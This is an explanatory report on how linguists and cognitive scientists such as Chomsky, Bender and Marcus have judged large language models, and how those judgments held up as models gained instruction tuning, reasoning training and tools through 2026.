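# Linguists' and cognitive scientists' judgments of large language models, and how those judgments fared

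## What language models are and who has judged them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since about 2020, several prominent linguists and cognitive scientists have argued that LLMs cannot really learn a language, grasp meaning or reason. Others in these fields have argued that they can, at least in part. The systems changed a good deal during the debate, so it helps to know which system each author was judging and what kind of claim the author was making.

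### Next-word prediction

Given the words "The dog chased the", a language model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.20 for "cat", 0.12 for "ball", and almost nothing for "of". (Real models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) In training, the words come from an actual document, so the training program can compare these probabilities with the word that came next. It measures the error as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that word. If the word is "cat", the error is 1.61. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections, would change the error, and it adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. If "cat" now gets 0.21, the error has fallen to 1.56. Training repeats this step across an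 enormous body of text.

To generate text, software picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. Nobody programs a grammar or a dictionary into the model.

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, gave one reason why learning to predict the next word might produce more than plausible filler: web text is so varied that it happens to contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, when a page gives a French sentence followed by its English translation, a network that can translate will predict the English better. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights (usually called parameters), and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. It could translate, summarize and answer questions to some degree without training for any of these tasks. But it also wrote about fires burning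 under water, and only about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable.

GPT-3 followed a year later, using the same idea in a model more than a hundred times larger. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it by putting a few worked examples of a task into the text and letting the model continue, without changing its weights. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic this way, or use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition. It did poorly on some reading tests and on judging whether one statement follows from another. Two of their cautions matter for the later dispute. They left open whether the model was learning a new task from the examples or recognizing one from its training data. They also checked for contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data, and found little effect on most tests but flagged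 a few scores as possibly inflated.

### Instruction tuning, reasoning and tools

After this first stage, a model continues text, whether or not the continuation does what a user asks. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in GPT-3. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model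 scored highly.

The effect was large for so little data. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and the same architecture. The tuned models also made up information about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). A tuned model still assigns probabilities to next tokens, so "it predicts the next word" remains a fair description of the mechanism, but it leaves out that training now favours text that people prefer, rather than text that resembles the web.

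Developers next used reinforcement learning to train language models to write out long chains of working before they answer. These are called reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems on AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high school students, with one attempt per problem. The company's earlier GPT-4o had solved 12%.

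OpenAI described its training only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a full account of a comparable method a few months later, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 attempts. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code, and gives the attempt a score $r_i$. The training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

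$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that four attempts are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0. Each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, whatever the working looked like. (The example leaves out a second reward, which carries the same weight, for laying the answer out in the required format.)

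During this training, the AIME score of DeepSeek's experimental model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its steps and try other approaches, though it had not been trained on worked solutions at this stage. The first stage of training, however, had already exposed it to a great deal of human mathematics. The method depends on answers that a program can check, and R1-Zero remained weak at writing and at open-ended questions.

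The last addition is tools. The model writes a search query, code or an instruction to click the mouse, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. A system that repeats this loop until it finishes a task is called an agent. Tools came before reasoning models (OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser and a way to run code in 2023), but long tasks became practical only once models could plan and correct themselves over many steps.

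This order matters because judgments of GPT-2 and GPT-3 applied only to the first stage. Suppose a critic wrote in 2020 that a system trained only to predict text would fail at some problem. That claim is not strictly refuted when a system with three further kinds of training or equipment solves the problem. But the claim does not carry over to the new system either, and the jump from GPT-4o to o1 shows how quickly a judgment about reasoning could go out of date.

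These are the systems that the critics mostly had in front of them:

| Date | System | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Next-word prediction only |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Next-word prediction only, at far larger scale |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Instruction tuning, with a chat interface for the public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Instruction tuning on a stronger base model |
| September 2024 to January 2025 | o1, DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
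| 2026 | Agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Reasoning combined with tools over long tasks |

### What models do as of December 2026

The leading models now carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra operates browsers and desktop programs, installs and tests software, and keeps searchable notes when a job involves more text than it can take in at once. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and it has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form that a computer can check line by line.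 The nonprofit METR rates models by their "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. For software tasks, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put this at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, released two and a half months later. The uncertainty range for the successor was 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), again found fast improvement that was becoming harder to measure.

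Models perform less consistently on tasks whose answers no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, describes how the research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none reached the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Part of the gap between benchmark scores and these results comes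 from the benchmarks themselves, because their designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. A high score is good evidence that a model can do the tasks in the test, but weaker evidence of any broader ability the test is meant to measure.

### Who the judges are

The scholars whose judgments this report covers come from three neighbouring fields. Theoretical linguists study what a grammar is and how people come to have one. The most famous of them, Noam Chomsky, founded generative linguistics, which treats grammar as a system of rules in the human mind. Generative linguists work from native speakers' judgments of sentences and from what children manage to learn, and engineering performance was never their main interest.

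Computational linguists write and test programs that process language, so they work much more closely with the technology. Emily Bender of the University of Washington is the best-known critic among them. Her view has hardly changed as newer systems have appeared. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) offers an alternative to the claim that LLMs reason: the system models the distribution of word forms in text, and the people testing it interpret the output as reasoning.

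Psychologists and cognitive scientists study how people learn, remember and infer, often by building models of those processes. Gary Marcus belongs in this group because he trained in cognitive psychology and studied how children learn the past tense, although he has also founded AI companies and Bender's article calls him an AI researcher. His criticism of LLMs continues a dispute that began decades before them, over whether thought requires explicit symbols or networks that learn from examples are enough.

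That dispute was partly between people from the same fields, because some of those who built neural networks had trained in psychology or linguistics. Geoffrey Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology. The psychologist David Rumelhart was his co-author on the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight affects the error. Jeffrey Elman, whose doctorate was in linguistics, used next-word prediction to study the mind well before it became a commercial product. In 1990 he published the result of training a small network to predict the next word of simple artificial sentences.

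### Three kinds of claim

"Language models do not understand language" can mean several things, and different evidence would count against each. The examples below are invented.

An explanatory claim concerns whether a model helps to explain human language or thought. One example is the claim that we can learn nothing about how Finnish children learn to inflect verbs from a network that inflects every Finnish verb correctly. The network's success can't refute this claim; one would have to compare the network with children, for example in the errors they make or the amount of language they need. Bender draws here on the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who use "makeism" for the belief that cognition can be rebuilt on a computer and that rebuilding it would explain it. Someone who rejects makeism can accept that a machine performs at any level and still deny that we can learn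 anything about people from it.

An in-principle claim is a claim that a kind of system can never have some property, whatever its size or training. An example is "No system that learns from text alone can know what 'heavy' means." Tests are relevant to this claim if its author thinks that knowing what "heavy" means would show up in behaviour. Otherwise, the claim has to be argued on philosophical grounds.

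A capability prediction says which observable tasks a system will or will not perform, such as "No language model will be able to tell which of two described objects would break a glass shelf." Testing it only requires waiting and giving models the task, with some care about contamination (test items appearing in the training data) and how many attempts to allow.

Writers often combine an in-principle claim with a prediction, and most of the trouble comes from the inference between the two. An example is "It cannot know what 'heavy' means, so it will fail the shelf test." If a model then passes the test, the author must give up either the claim that it cannot know what "heavy" means or the inference that it will therefore fail.

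A prediction of this sort also raises the question of who is competent to make it. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Ballantyne defines the term as passing judgment on questions in a field where one lacks the relevant expertise, usually on the strength of expertise in another. He counts people as experts in a field if they have enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret it well, so an expert can still be wrong, as Newton was about parts of physics. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer takes evidence or skills from more than one field. What a language model will be able to do in five years seems to be one of these questions. The answer depends on what a task demands, which linguists and psychologists know a good deal about, and on what training at a larger scale will produce, which they mostly do not study. Engineers also risk trespassing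 when they announce that a model has settled how children learn to talk.

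## The generative linguists' case that models do not learn human language

Chomsky set out the generative linguists' objection to language models in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), some 65 years before ChatGPT. He was arguing against the statistical models of the day, and much of what generative linguists now write about LLMs follows from his argument.

### Probability and grammar

The models Chomsky had in mind were Markov chains, which predict each word from a fixed number of words before it. He compared two strings that, he supposed, no English speaker had ever met, even in part:

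(a) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(b) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

A model that relies only on what has occurred before assigns both (a) and (b) a probability of zero. Yet English speakers immediately recognize that (a) is grammatical but meaningless and that (b) is ungrammatical. Chomsky concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "probable", and in 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence useless.

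Markov chains also have trouble with agreement between distant words. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb must be "fiddles" rather than "fiddle", however many times the speaker repeats "ever". A chain that predicts each word from the previous ten cannot get the verb right once more than ten "ever"s separate it from its subject.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in a 2011 essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He accepts the argument about distance but points out that it counts only against Markov chains. Other probabilistic models assign probabilities to tree-shaped sentence structures and have no fixed window. He rejects the argument from unseen sentences because statisticians routinely set aside some probability for combinations that are missing from the training text. Fernando Pereira had built such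 a model from newspaper text, and it made (a) 200,000 times as probable as (b). Norvig also trained a cruder model on books published between 1800 and 1954, in case Chomsky's famous sentence had appeared in the newspapers, and still got a ratio of about 10,000.

Statistics can therefore tell the two strings apart, but a weaker version of Chomsky's point still holds. These models also give "Effective green products sell well" a far higher probability than (a), although both are grammatical. Norvig counts this as a merit, since speakers notice that difference too. A generative linguist would reply that the probability conflates whether a sentence obeys the grammar with how likely anyone is to say it.

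Chomsky's deeper complaint, made at the MIT symposium that prompted Norvig's essay, was that statistical modellers take success to mean approximating unanalyzed data. He thought this notion of success was new in the history of science. In The Atlantic's *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (2012), he accepted that statistical methods could produce a good search engine but considered them shallow as science. Norvig answers that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right about its subject.

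### Competence and performance

Generative linguists separate competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Most people stumble over the sentence "The key the guest the porter greeted lost was brass", even though it only applies twice the rule that gives "the guest the porter greeted". It means that the porter greeted the guest, the guest lost the key, and the key was brass. On the generative account, the grammar allows the sentence, but processing it exceeds the speaker's memory. Slips of the tongue and abandoned sentences also belong to performance.

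In 1965 Chomsky wrote that the observed use of language may provide evidence about speakers' knowledge of their language but cannot be the subject matter of a serious linguistics. Norvig finds this perverse, and says he can't imagine Laplace declaring that observations of the planets are not the subject matter of orbital mechanics. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chomsky accepts observed use as evidence and denies only that describing it is the goal of linguistics.

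The distinction matters for LLMs because their training text is all performance. A perfect predictor of English text would predict the typing errors too. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, accept that neural networks are engineering achievements but argue that they make poor models of the mind, partly for this reason. They add that nobody knows how an individual trained network does what it does. Psychologists can't learn anything from a network, they argue, until someone has a theory of its inner workings that can be tested on people. This seems a fair demand, but it calls for more research on networks and doesn't show that the research would fail. Norvig had already suggested beginning with where a model succeeds, where it fails and how its learning depends on the amount of data.

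### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for innate grammar is that children hear too little evidence to learn their language without it. Linguists usually illustrate it with yes/no questions. Suppose a child hears pairs such as this one:

The dog is hungry. → Is the dog hungry?

At least two rules fit:

- **Order rule:** move the first "is" to the front.
- **Structure rule:** move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

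The order rule and the structure rule give the same result for short sentences, but they differ when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "The dog that is barking is hungry." The order rule moves the first "is", which belongs to the relative clause "that is barking", and gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The structure rule skips the whole subject, "the dog that is barking", and gives the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

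The order rule looks simpler because a learner can apply it by scanning from the left, without grouping the words into phrases. A learner who tried the simplest rule first would make the mistake and would need to hear questions with relative clauses to correct it. Generative linguists argue that children rarely hear such questions, yet do not make the mistake. They infer that children never consider the order rule, because something innate limits them to rules about structure. The belief that people are born with structure specific to language is called nativism, and it is still held. An article in The India Forum (2026) describes language as an evolved biological capacity and says that any child acquires any language through mere exposure.

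The argument has several possible weaknesses. Children may hear more of the decisive questions than linguists assume, or other sentences may teach them indirectly that words come in groups. If children do start with a preference for structure, it may not be specific to language. Norvig thinks people undeniably have some innate ability to learn language, but says nobody knows whether it is part of a more general ability.

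The case once had a mathematical version as well. In 1967 E. M. Gold proved that, for certain infinite families of languages, no strategy guarantees that a learner will identify the right language from example sentences. According to Norvig, Chomsky and others took this to mean that children must have an innate language organ. But Gold's proof requires the learner to be exactly right, even when someone chooses the examples to mislead. J. J. Horning showed in 1969 that if the grammars come with probabilities, a learner can recover them to within any margin of error, so the case now has to rest on facts about children.

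The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument bears on LLMs less directly than people often suppose, because an LLM's stimulus isn't poor. Its training text contains a great many questions with relative clauses, so its success in forming them doesn't show that a child could learn the rule from what a child hears. A better test would use a network trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, and researchers have run such experiments.

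### The 2023 New York Times essay

Most people outside linguistics met this case in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, which Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published in the New York Times on March 8, 2023. ChatGPT was then about three months old, and GPT-4 came out the following week. The essay began with the difference in data, arguing that a child builds a grammar quickly and unconsciously from "minuscule data" with the help of a genetically installed "operating system", whereas ChatGPT takes in hundreds of terabytes. This gap is real and is good evidence that models learn differently from children, but it doesn't show that they learn less.

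Next they distinguished explanation from description and prediction. "The apple falls", said after letting go of an apple, is a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause, gravity, and so also covers what would have happened under other conditions, such as the apple not falling if there were no gravity. They held that machine learning only describes and predicts because it posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws. This argument moves from how a system learns to what it can represent. If knowing about gravity helps to predict the next word of a physics textbook, training might produce something that plays the same role as that knowledge, much as OpenAI had argued for translation in 2019. They denied that this could happen for grammar, whose correct explanations "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data", but gave little argument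 for why not.

They illustrated it with "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They wrote that a program "may well" take it to mean that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They did not report testing this on ChatGPT.

A more fundamental objection concerns impossible languages, which are invented languages whose rules no human language uses. For example, a version of English could make a sentence negative by putting "no" after the third word, whatever that word is, as in "The old dog no that lives next door barks." The rule is easy to state, but it counts words and ignores sentence structure. Chomsky and colleagues said that universal grammar, the innate part of grammar that all people share, keeps humans from learning such languages in the normal way, while language models learn possible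 and impossible ones "with equal facility". If so, we learn nothing from a model's success with English about why human languages have the form they do.

Chomsky restated the point in an email to Gary Marcus a few days later. He wrote that a physical theory that described both things that happen and things that can't, without distinguishing them, would contribute nothing to physics. Better performance would not help, because the models would get better at impossible languages too, so the flaw was "a matter of principle, irremediable". This part of the case is stronger than the rest because researchers can test it. If models found impossible languages much harder than real ones, for reasons like those that make them hard for people, Chomsky would be wrong. The experiments so far have divided the field, with Ziv, Chemla and colleagues (2025) siding with Chomsky in *Biasless Language Models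 Learn Unnaturally* and others disagreeing.

The last premise was moral indifference. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars (make it habitable). ChatGPT listed considerations on both sides and said that, as an AI, it had no personal perspective. The essay compares this to the "banality of evil" and attributes it to a lack of intelligence. But the essay also mentions that programmers had restricted what ChatGPT could say on controversial subjects, to avoid a repeat of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that trolls had corrupted with racist and misogynistic material in 2016. The evasive answers were therefore at least partly OpenAI's choice, which makes them poor evidence of what a language model could do if its developer had chosen otherwise.

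The three authors concluded that these programs have "ineradicable defects" because they differ from human minds. They argued that the programs must either overgenerate, producing truths and falsehoods alike, or undergenerate, taking no position on anything. Even if the authors are right about every difference, their conclusion also depends on the premise that a system must work as people do to perform as well as they do, which the essay does not defend.

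### Replies and a partial defence

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, answered within two days. Downes (2023), in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, quotes him comparing Chomsky to people who dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993. Aaronson also thought that LLMs had "massively illuminated" at least one component of the human language faculty. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi went further and argued that LLMs refute Chomsky's whole approach. The linguist Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023).

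In a follow-up post, *On overexcitable children*, Aaronson imagined the Wright brothers' neighbours insisting that the Flyer only "seems-to-fly" and sidesteps the mystery of how birds do it. One of his readers objected that Chomsky would readily grant that LLMs are useful, even transformative, and was asking a scientific question about people. Both have a point. An aeroplane refutes the claim that machines cannot fly, but it reveals little about how birds do. The Times essay made claims both about what machines can do and about human language, so Aaronson's satire applies to only some of them.

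Aaronson and Chomsky also disagreed about how to build such systems. Aaronson wrote in the comments that if an AI comes to understand something, it will be because people gave it a general learning rule and many examples, without first working out what understanding is. According to Marcus, Chomsky thinks AI engineering is premature while human language acquisition remains a mystery. Developers have done well without an agreed theory of how children learn to talk, progressing from ChatGPT to the agents of 2026.

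The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski complained more specifically, in an email to a machine-learning mailing list, that a nonsense question gets a nonsense answer because the model mirrors the intelligence of the prompt. His earlier example appears in the Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023). When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. If the user first told it to reply "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did so, and a single failure may therefore reflect the way someone asked.

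In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus defended the essay but conceded that its examples were anecdotal. He added that single examples prove little about a system as erratic as ChatGPT. He also thought the essay was overwritten and engaged too little with the empirical literature. But he said Sejnowski's examples were just as anecdotal, and that ChatGPT had also failed a clear request that involved counting and sorting. He still agreed with the essay's conclusion that these systems were far from true AI and even further from explaining the human mind.

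His main argument was that correct behaviour doesn't reveal what produces it, since even a broken clock is right twice a day. But neither does wrong behaviour, as Geoffrey Hinton had pointed out in the same email exchange. When asked how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, ChatGPT said four, and so did a young man with a learning disability whom Hinton knew. Hinton asked whether anyone would conclude that the man understands nothing.

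### The 2025 restatement

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argued that LLMs can help linguists understand linguistic structure, processing and learning. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues rejected all their arguments in December 2025 in *Large language models are not about natural language*, the fullest recent version of the case. Their central claim is that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, whether or not people express them. An LLM, they argue, analyses only the "flattened" strings of words that people produce. In this respect, they see nothing new in LLMs compared with Markov's 1913 count of how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

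Bolhuis and colleagues add evidence from children and from brain imaging. At some stages children produce structures that do not occur in the adult speech around them. Linguists often discuss the example of English-speaking children who repeat the question word, as some do in "Who do you think who is in the box?" Bolhuis and colleagues see no resemblance between these stages and the way LLMs pick up patterns. Comparing the course of learning is useful because two learners can develop differently even if they end up with the same abilities.

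In the imaging studies, people tried to learn invented rules, or rules of an unfamiliar language. A network that includes Broca's area, a brain region long associated with grammar, responded differently when the rules depended on word position. Bever and colleagues, who had used the same evidence in 2023, conceded that people can master impossible rules too, but with the brain areas they use for general problem-solving. The Times essay had obscured this. So people and models can't differ simply in whether they learn these rules. To complete the comparison, someone would have to look inside a model to see whether it also handles the two kinds of rule differently.

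Bolhuis and colleagues also compare the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that xAI reportedly needs to run 100,000 chips in Memphis, a ratio of 3.5 million to one. This is much weaker evidence, because a data centre can serve many users at once and a system's power consumption doesn't show what grammar it has learned.

They also dispute an experiment by Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and others, in which models learned English better than impossible variants of it. They object that the variant the models learned worst shuffled the words at random, so it had no structure for anyone to learn. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, makes much the same objection.

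In the restatement, Bolhuis and colleagues drop much of the Times essay's case without saying so. The essay had ended by mocking the systems' "linguistic incompetence". Bolhuis and colleagues give no examples of sentences that a model misreads and do not criticize its morals. They accept that it can produce natural output, but liken it to something that quacks like a duck without being one, and hold that no LLM could become the real thing "in its current probabilistic form". Reasoning models still choose each token from a probability distribution, so this verdict presumably applies to them too, however well they perform.

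## The case that models handle word forms without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. Generative linguists doubt that language models learn human grammar, but Bender and Koller accepted that models learn a fair amount of grammar, including how English verbs agree with their subjects. The phrase "stochastic parrot" grew out of their argument about meaning a year later.

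### Form, meaning and intent

By "form", Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains communicative intents, the purposes people use expressions for. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the listener to close the window. Understanding the sentence means getting from the words to that intent. Intents don't have to be about physical things, since people also talk about bank accounts and imaginary worlds.

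An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. Listeners start from that meaning and use the situation to work out the speaker's intent. In one of the paper's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera". The listener has to know who Napoleon was and also realize that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

By these definitions, if the training data contain only form, they contain neither intents nor conventional meanings, so a system can't learn how form relates to either. The philosopher John Searle had made a related argument in 1980 with his Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. But Searle supposed that the answers could be as good as a Chinese speaker's, whereas Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently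 sensitive test.

### The octopus test

They illustrated the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

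Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to hang together. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what a coconut is. But he has noticed that B often answered similar messages with praise, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, because she assumes that whoever writes to her in English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. (GPT-2 did no better when Bender and Koller gave it the same plea.)

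O has never seen a coconut or a bear, and he has read only two people's chat. LLMs share the first limitation but not the second, since the web contains plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller replied that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and O would need to memorize infinitely many responses. This assumes that O learns by memorizing, but he could learn general rules instead, as people do when they learn to add without memorizing every sum.

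A second example does without the story. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and someone then asks it for the output of a program. Bender and Koller call this test "patently unfair", which is their point: the code doesn't include information on how to execute it. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize unit tests, which they counted as partial grounding. ("Grounding" is the usual term for connecting words to the world.)

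This looks like the weakest point in the argument. A language model predicts unit tests like any other text, without being specially equipped to recognize them, and it will predict the stated results better if it can work out what the code does. If stated results count as grounding, much ordinary text is also more than pure form, because people often write down what happened when somebody did something.

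Bender and Koller also cited evidence about how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants learning English can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from a screen. Because television shows things as well as naming them, these findings suggest that children need to interact with other people, which may not be true of every learner.

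It is also unclear what result would have changed their minds. They discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without example translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested it could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

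### The 2021 paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big. Most of the paper is about the models' environmental impact, expense and training data. One estimate they cite put the emissions from training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

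They also argued that a huge dataset can still draw on a narrow group of people. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow a dataset further. The developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which would also have removed pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another. Since nobody can check such collections after the fact, the paper recommended gathering only as much data as the developers could document.

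The claim about understanding takes up perhaps two of the paper's ten pages. Bender and colleagues first make it while complaining about wasted research effort, stating that models that do well on tests of language understanding don't understand language. They cite the octopus paper and experiments on BERT, an early Google model. In one, BERT's good score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance after researchers removed accidental clues in the wording by adding negated versions of the questions. This was good evidence about BERT, but it couldn't show what later models would learn.

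According to the paper, people automatically interpret a text by imagining what its author believes and intends, even when it has no author. It describes a language model as joining word forms by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Fluent output can therefore mislead people. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

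Most of these concerns don't depend on the claim that models lack understanding. Training would use the same electricity either way, and the data would be just as skewed or undocumented. The concern about readers depends on the claim only partly, since a system that understood perfectly could still produce falsehoods for which nobody was accountable. Slides by Bender (2025) list five risks from the paper, and a lack of understanding is not one of them, although the last is that synthetic text can mislead people.

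*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 forum post, counts at least seven distinct claims that people now make with the phrase "stochastic parrots", and argues that critics of LLMs benefit from treating them as one. People who reject the stochastic parrots paper because models can now prove theorems have answered only a small part of its argument.

### Bender's current view

Bender's 2026 encyclopedia article compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Bender grants that LLMs are more complex but says that "at a fundamental level" they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". A 2025 book by Bender and Alex Hanna makes the same argument. *Large language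 models have learned to use language* (2025), which disagrees with the book, quotes its claim that LLMs have "neither understanding nor communicative intent".

She also objects to describing the systems in human terms. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that "AI" doesn't make mistakes or answer questions, and they prefer the term "probabilistic automation systems". This is partly a dispute about words, since one can adopt their vocabulary and still ask how often the output is correct.

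On that question Bender has gone further than the octopus argument supports. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Her claim has some merit for a model trained only to imitate text, because that training rewards likely words whether or not they are true. But chance can't explain a model solving 98% of a set of research-level mathematics problems. When developers train a reasoning model on problems with checkable answers, they reward it for being correct.

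Some people ask how anyone knows that humans aren't stochastic parrots. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022 that he was one "and so r u". Bender (2024) refuses to discuss this with people who won't take her humanity as an axiom. In her slides, Bender (2026) also rejects a comparison between LLMs and Deafblind people. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas used it to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. She says that the comparison dehumanizes Deafblind people and that he can't show that LLMs have internal lives or relationships, as people do. The comparison doesn't damage her 2020 argument, which requires contact with the world and with other people, because someone can have that contact through touch.

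At least one sympathetic writer (Cybernetic Forests, *on flocks*) had extended the parrot metaphor to "stochastic flocks" but in 2026 stepped back from applying it to agents, though not to language models in general. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says more bluntly that "stochastic parrot" described models trained only to predict the next word, and that today's systems are nothing like them.

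### Replies that reject the definition

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided over whether LLMs understand what they read and write. They disagree partly about what "meaning" is.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus test wrongly assumes that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. They hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts in the mind. Someone who has the concept of a widow, for example, connects it with marriage, death and a surviving spouse. Piantadosi and Hill think LLMs probably capture important aspects of this kind of meaning. They also argue that researchers can't tell from a model's training data whether it has meanings, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

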